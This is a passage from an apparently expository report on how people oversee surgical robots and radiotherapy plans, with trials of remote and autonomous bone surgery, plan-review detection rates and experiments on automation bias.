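A bleeding patient cannot wait in the same way, so the local team would have to deal with the bleeding without the expert. Tian and colleagues expect that one surgeon could serve more hospitals at the same time because 5G networks have enough capacity, but the surgeon's attention is likely to be the tighter limit. Two sessions without a problem are too few to show how many patients one person can safely oversee.

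### Comparing remote and local planning

A larger study of the same robot has a comparison group. Ben Hmido and colleagues searched six databases for studies up to August 2025 that compared remote with local keyhole surgery in living patients. They screened 5,737 records and found one, by Dai and colleagues (2025), on people with broken pelvises. (The randomised trial came out later.)

Dai and colleagues looked back at 160 patients treated in Foshan. For 80 of them, experts 2,161 km away in Beijing planned the screw placement and positioned the robot's arm, and surgeons in Foshan inserted the pins and screws. For the other 80, the Foshan surgeons used the robot without help from the Beijing experts.

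| Outcome | Remote planning | Local planning | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly placed screws | 3 of 180 (1.7%) | 9 of 213 (4.2%) | 0.243* |
| Median operating time | 99 min | 120 min | 0.177 |
| Median blood loss | 20 mL | 50 mL | 0.001 |
| Median hospital stay | 16 days | 18.5 days | 0.206 |
| Median pelvic function score | 95 | 95 | 0.687 |

*This p-value covers all three grades of screw placement: excellent, good and poor.

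The rate of poorly placed screws was about 2.6 percentage points lower with remote planning. Treating each screw as independent gives a rough 95% confidence interval from 5.8 points lower to 0.7 points higher. The true interval is probably wider, because screws in the same patient share anatomy, images and surgeon. The difference in blood loss is statistically significant but too small to matter much to a patient.

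The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of distance. Patients in the remote group had both the Foshan surgeons and the Beijing experts, while the others had only the Foshan surgeons. Expert planning may have offset the harm from distance, making the results look similar even though distance mattered. A better comparison would have the same experts plan some operations from Beijing and others from inside the operating room.

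Other weaknesses make the results harder to trust. Dai and colleagues did not assign patients at random or report how they chose who received remote planning. The people who assessed recovery may have known which group each patient was in. Patients with local plans also received more screws, perhaps because their injuries were harder to fix or because the plans were less efficient. Dai and colleagues described the connection as stable but reported no measurements of delay.

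Ben Hmido and colleagues call the arrangement a "hybrid" because local surgeons kept the steps that depend on touch. They warn that the results may not apply to operations in which the remote surgeon does everything. But this division of labour is a large part of the study's value for understanding plan approval, because it suggests that a distant expert and a local surgeon can share an operation with results at least roughly similar to those of local surgery. We cannot tell from the study what would have happened if a machine had inserted the screws.

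### What the 2026 recommendations require

The recommendations by Fong and colleagues came from an international conference that the Clinical Robotic Surgery Association held in November 2025. Panels of specialists drafted 21 recommendations, and ten people without expertise in remote surgery then reviewed and approved them. Several authors work for companies that make surgical robots or provide remote surgery services.

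The strictest requirements apply at the patient's location. Every remote operation should have a qualified local surgeon who can either perform the procedure or control severe bleeding. This surgeon should be in the operating room during the critical parts of a high-risk operation, but otherwise need only be in the building and available throughout. An operation is high-risk if the chance of bleeding badly enough to need a transfusion is above 1.5%, and a patient's poor health can also make it high-risk.

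Prostate removal would usually fall below the threshold if bleeding were the only criterion. The randomised trial and a recent American operation nevertheless both kept more help nearby than the minimum this implies. On 25 October 2026, Vipul Patel removed a man's prostate while operating from a hospital 35 miles away in Florida. A qualified surgeon was in the room with the patient, according to ABC News' *Doctor performs surgery on patient at hospital 35 miles away using robotics* (2026).

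It was the first remote operation of this kind between two hospitals in the United States, and was part of a study authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. The study had already included nearly a dozen operations between Orlando and Luanda in Angola, more than 7,000 miles apart. A signal in optical fibre needs at least 110 ms to travel that distance and back, compared with less than 1 ms for the Florida link. ABC News mentions the surgeon in the room but gives no rules for monitoring the link or taking over. Patel said that safety and technical performance were still being studied.

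Under the recommendations, the link's total delay should be below 300 ms, and ideally below 200 ms. The network should have a back-up that takes over automatically and should be available 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of failure a year. If those five minutes came in a single outage at a random time, the chance of it affecting a given two-and-a-half-hour operation would be roughly 1 in 3,400. A hospital that performs many remote operations should still expect to lose a link eventually.

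The system must also warn both teams when the network or other conditions change. Fong and colleagues advise surgeons to consider the state of the network before a risky step, such as cutting or repairing a major blood vessel. This is a sensible time to decide, because postponing such a step is much easier than handing it over halfway through. Permission given at the start of an operation also may not be enough for a later step if the link has deteriorated.

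The recommendations require the two hospitals to agree on an emergency plan covering severe bleeding, changes in the patient's condition and failures of the robot or network, but they set no numerical threshold at which the local surgeon must take over. A briefing before the operation should settle who decides in each type of emergency. The whole team must rehearse detaching the robot quickly, switching to open surgery and coping with a lost connection before starting a remote surgery programme, and periodically afterwards.

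The experts agreed less about who should answer for a bad outcome. Only 76% supported sharing liability among the whole team, the lowest vote for any of the 21 recommendations, though the outside reviewers approved it unanimously. A vague division of responsibility could weaken oversight if each surgeon assumes the other will act. The recommendations reduce this risk by requiring the team to agree on responsibilities, and tell the patient about them, before the day of the operation.

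### The fallback at the bedside

A local surgeon is useful even when the network works perfectly. Fong and colleagues list two conversions among 17 procedures carried out between Baltimore and Rome and reported in 2003. One patient developed a severe heart rhythm disturbance, and in the other, scar-like tissue made it impossible to free the kidney properly. A faster or more reliable link would not have prevented either conversion.

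A local surgeon who can end an operation safely may not be able to finish it. In the randomised trial, the local surgeon could take over the robot and complete the remaining steps. Tian and colleagues also write that the local surgeons could have completed the robot-assisted operation without remote control. Under the 2026 recommendations, a local surgeon who can control bleeding meets the minimum, even if they cannot perform the whole procedure. If such a surgeon had to take over, the patient might need a transfer to another hospital or a second operation.

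The higher standard is safer but reduces one of the main benefits of remote surgery. A hospital that already has a surgeon able to do the whole operation gains the remote surgeon's expertise rather than access to surgery it could not otherwise offer. The orthopaedic arrangement suits this situation well. The local surgeons know how to insert screws, and Tian and colleagues think the system is best used to let a senior surgeon help with complicated placements.

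The fallback also has to be fast enough for the step in progress. During kidney surgery, the surgeon often clamps the artery that supplies the kidney, which cuts off fresh blood until the clamp comes off. In the remote group of the randomised trial, the clamp stayed on for a median of 16 minutes. A local surgeon who needed five minutes to reach the console and understand the situation would use up almost a third of that time. If the artery tore, five minutes would be far too long, which is a good reason to require the local surgeon to be in the room for the dangerous parts.

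*Robotic telesurgery* (Sun, Cai and Ji, 2026) identifies emergency care, training and coordination between the two teams as risks that differ from those of local surgery. The patient studies provide little evidence about how well teams manage these risks, because the local surgeon seldom has to take over during a successful operation. Rehearsals can provide some of this evidence if hospitals measure them. For example, a hospital could cut the link without warning during a difficult step of a rehearsal and record how long the local surgeon takes to notice, gain control and make the patient safe.

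## Surgical and radiation machines that follow an approved plan

Most machines that carry out an approved plan on patients, such as those that cut bone or deliver radiation, work a few metres from the person who approved it. Network delay hardly affects them, so their failures show more clearly what approval can and cannot prevent. Surgeons have rarely measured how many bad plans they would notice, but radiotherapy departments have found that their reviewers missed between a third and three-fifths of the errors they could have caught.

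### From the scan to the cut

Surgeons used ROBODOC, the bone-milling robot, on hips before they used it on knees. A hip replacement follows much the same steps as the knee operation described earlier. The surgeon fits a model of the implant's stem into the scanned thigh bone and approves its position, and the team fixes the leg in a rigid holder before registration. The surgeon can stop the robot during milling. A monitor attached to the bone also pauses the cutter if the bone moves, and the team has to repeat registration before milling resumes.

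Registration is the step at which a good plan can become a bad one without anyone changing it. The software knows where each landmark pin is in the scan, and the robot measures where each pin is in the room. The software then looks for the rotation R and the shift t that make

Σ |R pᵢ + t − qᵢ|²

as small as possible, where pᵢ is the position of pin i in the scan and qᵢ is its measured position in the room. The same rotation and shift then carry the whole plan onto the patient.

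Small errors in measuring the pins can cause larger errors at the cut. Suppose two pins are 100 mm apart, and the robot measures one 0.5 mm too far to the left and the other 0.5 mm too far to the right. The plan is then rotated by 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees. A cut on the line through the pins, 200 mm from their midpoint, will be 2 mm out of place.

In this example, the measured pins are 100.005 mm apart, almost exactly as in the scan, so the fit looks nearly perfect and the team would not see the usual warning sign. A third pin well away from the line would give the team a better chance of seeing the error. They could also touch the tool to a recognisable point on the bone near the planned cut.

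Registering a surgical plan to bone depends on pins, sensors and the people who use them, as well as on the bone. Yip and Das write that bone is stiff enough for surgeons to register plans "without fail and without loss of accuracy", which may be true of the bone itself. But they also report that NeuroMate, a robot for brain surgery, is less accurate when it locates markers on the head by ultrasound than when the skull is clamped in a frame, although the ultrasound error stays below 2 mm.

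Soft organs are much harder to register. Navaratnam, Abdul-Muhsin and Humphreys (2018), in *Updates in Urologic Robot Assisted Surgery*, describe systems that lay a model made from earlier scans over the surgeon's live view. For the prostate, the model's surface was 1 to 5 mm from the real one. The model also doesn't change shape when the surgeon cuts or pulls on the organ.

### The ROBODOC hip trial

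Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned 154 patients in Germany to hip replacement with ROBODOC or by hand and followed them for two years.

| Outcome | ROBODOC | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to manual surgery because the system failed | 13 of 74 | Not applicable |
| Average operating time | 107 min | 82 min |
| Average difference in leg length | 1.8 mm | 9.6 mm |
| Average tilt of the implant in the bone | 0.34° | 0.84° |
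| Dislocated hips | 11 of 61 | 3 of 80 |
| Repeat surgery for dislocation or limping | 8 of 61 | 0 of 78 |

The robot did better than the surgeons on the measures that the plan described. Its patients' legs were more nearly equal in length, and their implants sat straighter. But far more of their new hips dislocated. In every repeat operation, the surgeons found a torn tendon of the gluteus medius, a muscle that steadies the pelvis in walking. Honl and colleagues concluded that muscle damage caused the extra dislocations.

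ROBODOC's plan specified a cavity in bone but did not represent the muscle, so a surgeon could study the plan closely and find nothing wrong with it. A careful surgeon could in principle spot a faulty plan on the screen, such as one with an implant of the wrong size, and someone could find a registration error by comparing the robot's position with the bone. But damage to the muscle would be visible only to someone looking at the muscle during the operation.

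The figures for dislocation and repeat surgery leave out the 13 patients whose operations the surgeons finished by hand. This weakens the randomised comparison but probably does not explain the result. Even if none of those 13 hips had dislocated, the dislocation rate would have been 15% in the robot group, against 4% in the other group.

It is less clear how much of the damage the robot caused. *No functional impairment after Robodoc total hip arthroplasty* explains that the leg has to stay fixed in an extreme position, which might harm the muscles that move it outwards. To test this, the researchers recorded how 25 ROBODOC patients and 25 patients who had conventional surgery walked six months after their operations. Neither group walked normally, but the loss of outward hip movement did not differ significantly between them. With 25 patients in each group, the study could easily have missed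 an injury that affected only some patients.

The route to the joint may also matter. *Clinical, functional, and radiological outcomes of robotic assisted versus conventional total hip*, a review of randomised trials, reports that Honl's two surgeons went in from the front and side, a route that passes close to the gluteus medius. In an earlier American trial of ROBODOC, surgeons went in from behind. The harm in Germany may therefore have come from the combination of robot, leg position and surgical route, and nobody could see that combination in the planned cavity.

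The 13 conversions, about one operation in six, were a different kind of failure, in which the system became unusable and the surgeon had to take over. The surgeon was beside the patient and knew how to do the hip operation by hand, so it could still be completed. A remote hospital whose robot failed this often would regularly need a local surgeon who could perform the whole operation.

### What later trials added

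Later studies of robotic hip replacement have been more reassuring about harm but have found little benefit to patients. Even in the German trial, the robot group's advantage in pain and function at 12 months had disappeared by 24 months. Nakamura, Sugano and colleagues followed 146 hips for at least five years in *A Comparison between Robotic-assisted and Manual Implantation of Cementless Total Hip Arthroplasty* (2010). At ten years, Nakamura's robotic-surgery patients averaged 97 on a Japanese hip score and the manual-surgery patients 96, according to a review, *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty*. The review also includes a 2018 study by Bargar in which robotic-surgery patients did significantly better on three of nine measures, mostly related to pain.

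Results in knees follow a similar pattern. *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty* describes the first 100 knees that a Frankfurt surgeon replaced with ROBODOC. The leg's alignment matched the plan in 97 of them and was within one degree of it in the other three. Technical problems forced the surgeon to finish five by hand, a much lower rate than in the hip trial.

A larger trial tested MAKO, a robot whose cutter the surgeon moves within a planned boundary. The University of Warwick's *RACER-Knee Study Quick Summary* reports that 339 people at ten British hospitals had a knee replacement with either MAKO or standard instruments. X-rays showed that the robot was more precise. A year later, its patients had no less pain and moved no better than the other patients.

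A machine can thus follow a plan very accurately without making the patient any better off. Either the extra accuracy is too small to matter, or the plan sets the wrong target. Surgeons cannot tell which by comparing the result with the plan. They have to track patients' outcomes for long enough to see how the patients do.

### Monogram's knee robot

Monogram Technologies, an American company, developed the newest bone robot of this kind, which uses a saw for knee replacements. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared a semi-autonomous version in March 2025. In July, a hospital in Ahmedabad, India, used the fully autonomous version on a patient for the first time. Douglas Unis, the surgeon who founded Monogram, called the operation "flawless". According to MedTech Dive, it began a trial of 102 knee replacements across India, with three months of follow-up.

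Zimmer Biomet, a large implant maker, bought Monogram that autumn and expected to sell the semi-autonomous version with its own implants by early 2027 (Zimmer Biomet, 2025). In February 2026, it described the other version as "surgeon-guided, fully autonomous" and still in clinical trials (Zimmer Biomet, 2026). In Yip and Das's terms, a robot guided by a surgeon has supervised autonomy. The company does not appear to have published results from the Indian trial as of early December 2026.

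When results appear, 102 operations will be enough to reveal common problems but not rare ones. If the robot caused a serious injury in one patient in a hundred, there would be a 36% chance of no such injury in the trial. Three months is also short, since Honl and colleagues found only after two years that the early advantage of their robot-assisted hip replacements did not last.

Monogram had already tested its robot over a long distance, in March 2023 according to Medical Device Network. From New York, Unis replaced the knee of a cadaver in Austin, Texas. *Monogram Orthopedics completes 1st remote robotic surgery from 1.7K miles away*, in Becker's Spine Review, reports that Unis ran the robot with a foot pedal. A pedal cannot steer a saw through a knee, so the robot presumably followed a prepared path while Unis controlled when it moved. This is closer to plan approval than the remote bone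 operations on patients, in which a local surgeon inserted the screws.

Unis described the delay as minimal. A signal takes at least 27 ms to travel 1,700 miles and back through optical fibre, far less than a surgeon's reaction time.

With a pedal of this kind, a surgeon can approve the plan continuously instead of once, provided the robot stops when the surgeon lifts their foot or the link breaks. But the pedal detects only whether the surgeon's foot is down. If the video deteriorated while the commands still got through, as happened on the overloaded link that Akasaka and colleagues tested, the saw would continue until the surgeon decided the picture was too poor and lifted their foot. The demonstration could not test how well a surgeon makes that decision with a living patient.

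Zimmer Biomet's current plans take account of the problem that ROBODOC exposed. In November 2026 the company introduced Surgeon-Guided Autonomy, a concept that would connect planning, surgery and recovery. Health Data Management's *Zimmer Biomet wants what happens after knee surgery to shape the next* (2026) reports on a presentation by Jonathan Vigdorchik, a surgeon and the company's chief science officer, who said that the state of the muscles and ligaments can require changes to even a careful plan during a knee operation. The article suggests judging a future system partly by whether it detects when its plan's assumptions have failed and lets the surgeon step in.

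Vigdorchik also described carrying some measurements to the operating room on a sheet of paper and entering them into the robot. Each such transfer could make the robot's plan differ from the one the surgeon has in mind, so the surgeon should check the version the robot has loaded.

### Planning on a live picture

Aquablation, a treatment for an enlarged prostate, avoids much of the gap between scan and operation. An ultrasound probe shows the prostate while the patient is on the table, and the surgeon marks the image to show which tissue to remove. A robotic arm then cuts that tissue away by moving a high-pressure jet of salt water back and forth and from side to side. Navaratnam and colleagues list the device, AquaBeam, alongside robots that surgeons steer by hand, but with AquaBeam the surgeon approves a contour and the machine cuts the tissue.

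The picture is minutes old instead of days or weeks, and nobody has to match an old scan to a soft organ. The surgeon still has to recognise the edges correctly on an ultrasound image, including the edges of whatever the jet must avoid, and the system must keep the jet and the picture aligned. Because the jet changes the tissue as it cuts, the surgeon cannot rely on the first picture for the whole cut. A live plan gives the surgeon fresher information but less time to examine it, and makes it harder for a colleague to review that information beforehand.

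### How many errors a plan review catches

Radiotherapy comes closest to a large-scale test of plan approval. A doctor prescribes a dose and marks the tumour on a scan, and a planner uses software to work out the beams. A medical physicist reviews the plan before the machine delivers it, usually over many sessions. Nobody can see the radiation, so a person watching the treatment is unlikely to notice a wrong dose.

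In *Quality control quantification (QCQ)*, Ford, Terezakis and colleagues (2012) examined reports from two American clinics of errors that had not harmed a patient. They judged which of 15 common checks could have caught each of 292 potentially severe incidents and a sample of 30 milder ones. The physicist's plan review could have caught 63%, and no other single check reached 50%. Seven checks together could have caught 97%, and adding more did not help.

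Those percentages describe what a check could catch if the person doing it noticed everything. Later papers sometimes treat them as actual detection rates. *Development and validation of a checklist for use with automatically generated radiotherapy*, for example, cites the 63% as the share of errors that physicists detect.

Actual performance was worse. In *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors in radiation*, Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016) studied 356 potentially serious near misses that arose before physicists reviewed the treatment plan. Physicists could have caught 180 of them at the review, and 125 of those reached it. They caught 47 of the 125, or 38%.

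That rate comes from voluntary staff reports, which could bias it either way. Physicists may correct a plan without reporting it, which would make reviews look less effective than they are. Errors that nobody noticed are also missing from the reports, which would make reviews look more effective than they are.

In a second experiment, Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by planting 17 realistic errors in six mock patient charts (*Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans to quantify the effectiveness of the*). Eight physicists reviewed the charts as they would real ones, giving 113 chances to catch an error. They caught 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from 58% to 75%.

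| Planted error | Detected | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong beam centre, shown on an X-ray-like image | 93% | 70–99% |
| Planned dose different from the prescription | 92% | 67–99% |
| Invalid quality check | 85% | 58–96% |
| Wrong beam centre in the planning system | 38% | 18–64% |
| Plan based on the wrong CT scan | 0% | 0–39% |

Physicists were very good at noticing that two doses differed. They were much better at catching a misplaced beam centre on an image than in the planning system. How a plan appears on screen may therefore matter as much as the reviewer's skill, though these were separate errors, and other differences between them could have contributed to the gap in detection.

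None of the physicists who reviewed the wrong-scan error noticed it. Only a few reviewed it, so the true detection rate could be as high as 39%, but the result is still worrying for surgery. A plan made carefully on the wrong scan, or on a scan of the right patient taken before the anatomy changed, can be internally consistent, so a reviewer who looks for contradictions within it will not find any.

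The 67% may also be higher than the rate in everyday work. The mock charts had about three errors each, and people who keep finding errors are likely to keep looking. In a clinic, a physicist might review many sound plans in a row. The figure also doesn't show how many sound plans the physicists would have rejected.

Better tools can help reviewers. The checklist study concerned plans written by software, so it is especially relevant to surgeons who approve a robot's proposal. Physicists and trainees found more errors with the checklist than without it, but overwhelmingly disliked its length. A much shorter version worked about as well. In *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes and incident* (Riegel, Polvorosa and colleagues, 2022), ten physicists took a list of 46 high-risk ways a plan can fail and looked for the step in their own process that would catch each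 one. A surgical team could do the same before it starts using a robot.

Several imperfect checks can together catch most errors. Ford and colleagues found that, on average, four different checks could have detected each severe incident they studied. If each check independently caught 38% of errors, four would catch 1 − 0.62⁴, or about 85%. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because four people looking at the same wrong scan could all make the same mistake.

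### The right dose for the wrong patient

A treatment can also go wrong after a sound review. *Implementation of Incident Learning in the Safety and Quality Management of Radiotherapy* describes 33 reports from a new radiotherapy programme that treated 1,262 patients. Five of the reported errors reached a patient. In one, staff treated a patient using the plan of another patient with the same last name. They discovered the mistake that afternoon, when the second patient came in for treatment.

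The staff needed to confirm, at the moment of delivery, that the plan on the machine belonged to the person on the table. The plan was presumably fine for the person it belonged to, so reviewing it more carefully would not have helped, and nothing in it would have made the machine stop.

In a second incident, someone changed the plan but forgot to move the beam centre to match, so the machine delivered the prescribed dose to the wrong part of the body. If a plan changes after approval, the earlier approval covers only the parts that stayed the same, and it is easy to misjudge which parts those are.

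The same programme's physicists caught other errors in time. In two cases, the planner had adjusted the beam but not its outline, and the physicist noticed during the plan review. The review therefore stopped some errors before they reached a patient, but not all of them.

### Checks that do not depend on attention

Radiotherapy departments also use automated checks, which are not affected by fatigue or boredom. In an independent recalculation, a second program calculates the dose from the approved plan. If its result differs from the planning software's by more than a set amount, the physicist investigates. This can expose a fault in the planning software but not a wrong prescription or a wrong scan, because both programs start from the same inputs.

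In a test delivery, the machine delivers the plan to a detector before it treats the patient, and the physicist compares the measured dose with the planned one. Test deliveries are common for intensity-modulated radiotherapy, in which the machine varies the strength of the beam across the target. They are the most direct way to check that the machine will do what the doctor approved.

Test deliveries caught few of the errors that people reported. In AuntMinnie's *Exploiting log files for optimal radiotherapy QA*, the physicist Sasa Mutic, a co-author of Ford's study, puts their sensitivity at just a few percent and says that "nothing was less effective". This is probably because most errors begin in planning, and a test delivery only shows whether the machine can deliver the plan accurately, even if the plan is bad.

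The test still has value. Staff report only the errors they notice, and a slightly miscalibrated machine may affect every patient for months before anyone notices. Catching a rare fault of that kind could justify a test that seldom finds anything. But test deliveries are the wrong tool for catching planning errors.

A less laborious alternative is to check the machine's own record of its movements. *Catching errors with patient-specific pretreatment machine log file analysis* (Rangaraj, Zhu and colleagues) describes a largely automatic check of this kind in clinical use. Sun, Rangaraj and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of the efficiency and effectiveness of independent dose calculation followed by*, started from the common view that no single method can detect every error. They combined log analysis with an independent dose recalculation and compared the combination with conventional measurement.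 Log analysis can miss errors caused by a faulty position sensor, because the machine and its log both rely on that sensor.

Software can also do some of the reviewer's work. Gopan and colleagues estimated in 2016 that automatic plan checking could have detected 29% of the events in their hospital's records and 64% of those in an international database. Software is well suited to comparing a plan with a prescription, a check that physicists do well when attentive but may skip on a busy day. Automating this check would give physicists more time for questions that software handles badly, such as whether the treatment makes sense for the patient.

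Bone surgeons could use several of these methods. A second program could check the planned cut against the scan, the robot could trace its path above the bone before cutting, and the team could compare the robot's log with the plan afterwards. These checks would not have protected the tendons in the German hip trial, because every check would have compared the robot with a plan that left the tendons out.

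### Which conditions failed

The five conditions of meaningful oversight separate these failures better than the type of machine does.

| Failure | Condition affected | Where someone could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Torn tendons after ROBODOC surgery | Information: the plan covered only bone | At the operating table, by watching the muscle |
| Plan based on the wrong scan | Information: the reviewer had the wrong picture of the patient | By comparing the scan's name and date with the patient's record |
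| Overlooked mismatch between dose and prescription | Judgement: the reviewer had the facts but missed the conflict | In an automatic comparison |
| Plan registered to the wrong place on the bone | Faithful execution | By touching a known point near the cut |
| Another patient's plan on the machine | Faithful execution | By confirming identity just before treatment |
| ROBODOC failing during surgery | Faithful execution, but timely intervention worked | At the operating table, where the surgeon took over |

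Asking reviewers to be more careful helps mainly with failures of judgement. To catch a plan that leaves out the muscle or uses the wrong scan, the reviewer needs different information. If the machine loads another patient's plan, the error usually happens after the reviewer has finished.

Staff can also usefully intervene later in radiotherapy than in robotic bone surgery. Radiotherapy usually takes many sessions, so staff who find an error after the first can often correct the rest, and Ford's most effective combination of checks included a weekly look at the patient's chart. A surgeon cannot put milled bone back, so a bone robot needs stronger checks before it starts and someone able to stop it while it cuts.

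None of these errors clearly involved a lack of authority, but incident reports are unlikely to reveal one. A physicist who has doubts about a plan but lets it through because the patient is already waiting may never file a report. Hospitals could check for this directly by recording how often reviewers send plans back and whether they do so less often when the schedule is tight.

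## Experiments on people who supervise automation

After approving a plan, a supervisor may watch the machine for a long time before anything goes wrong, then have only seconds to understand the problem and act. In laboratory experiments outside surgery, people who have been watching automation often take over more slowly or less well than people who have been doing the task themselves, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. People in these experiments also accepted wrong proposals, sometimes after looking at the evidence against them. Neither effect appears in every study, and very few studies have tested surgeons.

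### Taking over after a failure

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, tested people on a simulated car-navigation task. Some people worked unaided, and others used an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. Depending on the group, the system recommended a choice, acted once the person agreed, acted unless the person objected, or acted entirely by itself. The system then failed, and everyone had to decide unaided.

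People who had worked with the automation took longer to decide after it failed, and those with poorer situation awareness were slower. The automation users had noticed the basic facts about as well as people working by hand, but understood less well what those facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working out decisions to passively receiving them. If they are right, telling supervisors to watch more closely will not fully solve the problem, because these people had already been watching.

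The arrangement closest to plan approval is one in which the system acts once a person agrees. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), the group with this arrangement slowed down the most. But the paper also cites the experiment as evidence that keeping people partly involved preserves awareness, so it does not settle which level of automation is best.

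Misunderstanding what the machine is doing can be fatal. Endsley lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, in which the crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they intended an angle of 3.3 degrees. At a typical approach speed, the intended descent would have been about a quarter as fast. If that is what happened, the aircraft followed the crew's instruction correctly, and the crew needed to notice that it was not the instruction they had intended to give.

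Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, gave thirty people a more demanding control task and varied how they shared the work with a computer. Having the computer carry out the actions improved performance the most while the automation worked, but made recovery worse when it failed. Having the computer choose between options was less harmful and was associated with better situation awareness. Plan approval in surgery usually automates execution, the part that made recovery harder in this experiment.

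### Approving a wrong diagnosis

The first of two experiments by Manzey and colleagues is a close laboratory equivalent of plan approval. They trained 56 engineering students to look after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a fault occurred, the students had to identify it, order the right repair and keep the oxygen and pressure within limits during the repair.

One group worked entirely by hand. The other three had a computer aid for part of the session. The most advanced version proposed a diagnosis and a plan, then carried out the plan once the student confirmed it. The students could check any diagnosis by opening the relevant readings. The researchers told them the aid was not perfect and warned them to check it before ordering a repair.

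The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

| What the computer did | Students who got the last fault wrong |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 of 14 |
| Proposed a diagnosis | 6 of 14 |
| Proposed a diagnosis and a list of actions | 7 of 14 |
| Proposed both and acted once the student confirmed | 5 of 14 |

When the aid worked properly, diagnoses were almost always right, compared with about 91% for students working by hand. But when the aid was wrong, many students followed it and made a mistake that almost nobody made without it. The groups were small, and the differences between the three versions of the aid were not statistically significant. For the version that needed confirmation, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 65%.

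Students with that version ordered a repair after 21 seconds on average, compared with about 28 for students with either of the other two. All three versions proposed the same diagnoses, so having the machine do the rest of the work seems to have made people quicker to accept them. Students with that version also skipped more of the checks on the hardest faults, especially checks that required them to try an action and see how the system responded.

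Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. They spent no longer on those readings than they had when the aid was right, whereas students who caught the mistake slowed down sharply. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". A hospital therefore cannot rely on a record that a surgeon opened every page of a plan, because the surgeon may have looked at the crucial image without taking it in.

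### What training and experience change

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues tested whether seeing the aid fail would make people more careful. They gave 88 students the version that acted once they confirmed. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then worked correctly for either 5 or 20 faults before making a mistake at the end.

Of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before, 9 accepted the last wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen an early failure. The early failure also reduced students' trust in the aid, and this trust recovered slowly as the aid continued to work. Their checking did not decline as trust returned. They looked at 97% of the necessary readings throughout, compared with 92% for students who had not seen an early failure.

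The number of correct diagnoses before the final mistake made no clear difference. Six of 44 students accepted the mistake after 5 correct diagnoses, and five of 44 after 20. This does not rule out a gradual loss of vigilance over months of work, because the session lasted at most two hours.

As soon as each student had decided, the researchers also stopped the simulation and asked what the student had seen. Six of the 11 who accepted the wrong diagnosis had not checked everything. Four had checked everything but could not correctly recall what the readings showed, and three of these remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. Only one student knew about the contradiction and accepted the diagnosis anyway.

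These results suggest a fairly easy way to prepare people who approve plans, by including a convincing but wrong plan in their training. The results also fit the earlier suspicion that radiotherapy physicists do better on mock charts full of errors than in everyday work.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on two related problems. Complacency means monitoring a machine too little, and it appears when other tasks compete for people's attention. Automation bias can also make people miss a problem because the machine has not pointed it out. A warning or ordinary practice may not be enough to prevent these problems.

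Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not remove complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias, which also affects teams. This is consistent with the benefit of early failures, which reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, as two students still accepted the second wrong diagnosis. Seniority therefore does not guarantee protection from either problem, and neither does adding a colleague who sees the same proposal.

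Complacency could be a particular problem when one surgeon supervises several patients, as the Beijing surgeon did, because the patients compete for attention.

### How the effects change with more automation

A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Automation counted as greater if the machine did more of a given stage of the work or took over later stages, such as choosing and carrying out actions. Jamieson and Skraaning, who are sceptical about this kind of research, think the meta-analysis used reasonable criteria for choosing studies.

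The experiments measured very different things, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. A value of +1 means the measure always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
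| Performance by hand after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally helped while it worked and made failures harder to handle. The correlations measure how consistently performance changed, but not by how much, because they use rankings that count a large drop and a barely significant one equally.

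The evidence on awareness is weaker than the evidence on routine performance. Five studies found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found a rise. The overall result only just passed a one-sided significance test. Some studies measured awareness by questioning people. Others counted errors that the researchers attributed to a lack of awareness, and this method makes it harder to show that poor awareness caused the errors.

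The trade-off looked much stronger in experiments where the automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing an action for them. In those experiments, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. This would matter for plan approval, because a robot that proposes a strategy is already choosing an action. However, only two of the six studies in this group seem to have measured manual performance after a failure. Both came from the same Berlin laboratory, and one is the life-support experiment with 56 students.

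How well the results apply to skilled work is also uncertain, partly because only three of the 18 studies used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces at all, because a complex system's behaviour emerges from the interaction of many parts. Members of an operating team notice different things and correct one another, while a student at a screen has no such help. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it will go wrong in a hospital.

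### Why reliable automation can leave a harder job

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic five-step explanation of why automation makes its own failures harder to handle (Bainbridge, 1983).

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. They leave the rest to a person, including unexpected failures.
2. Taking over requires skill in controlling the process by hand. Working out what has gone wrong also requires an understanding of the process.
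3. People keep both kinds of skill by using them.
4. Automation removes most of the opportunities to use them.
5. The person is therefore likely to be out of practice when the machine fails, and a failure usually demands more skill than normal operation.

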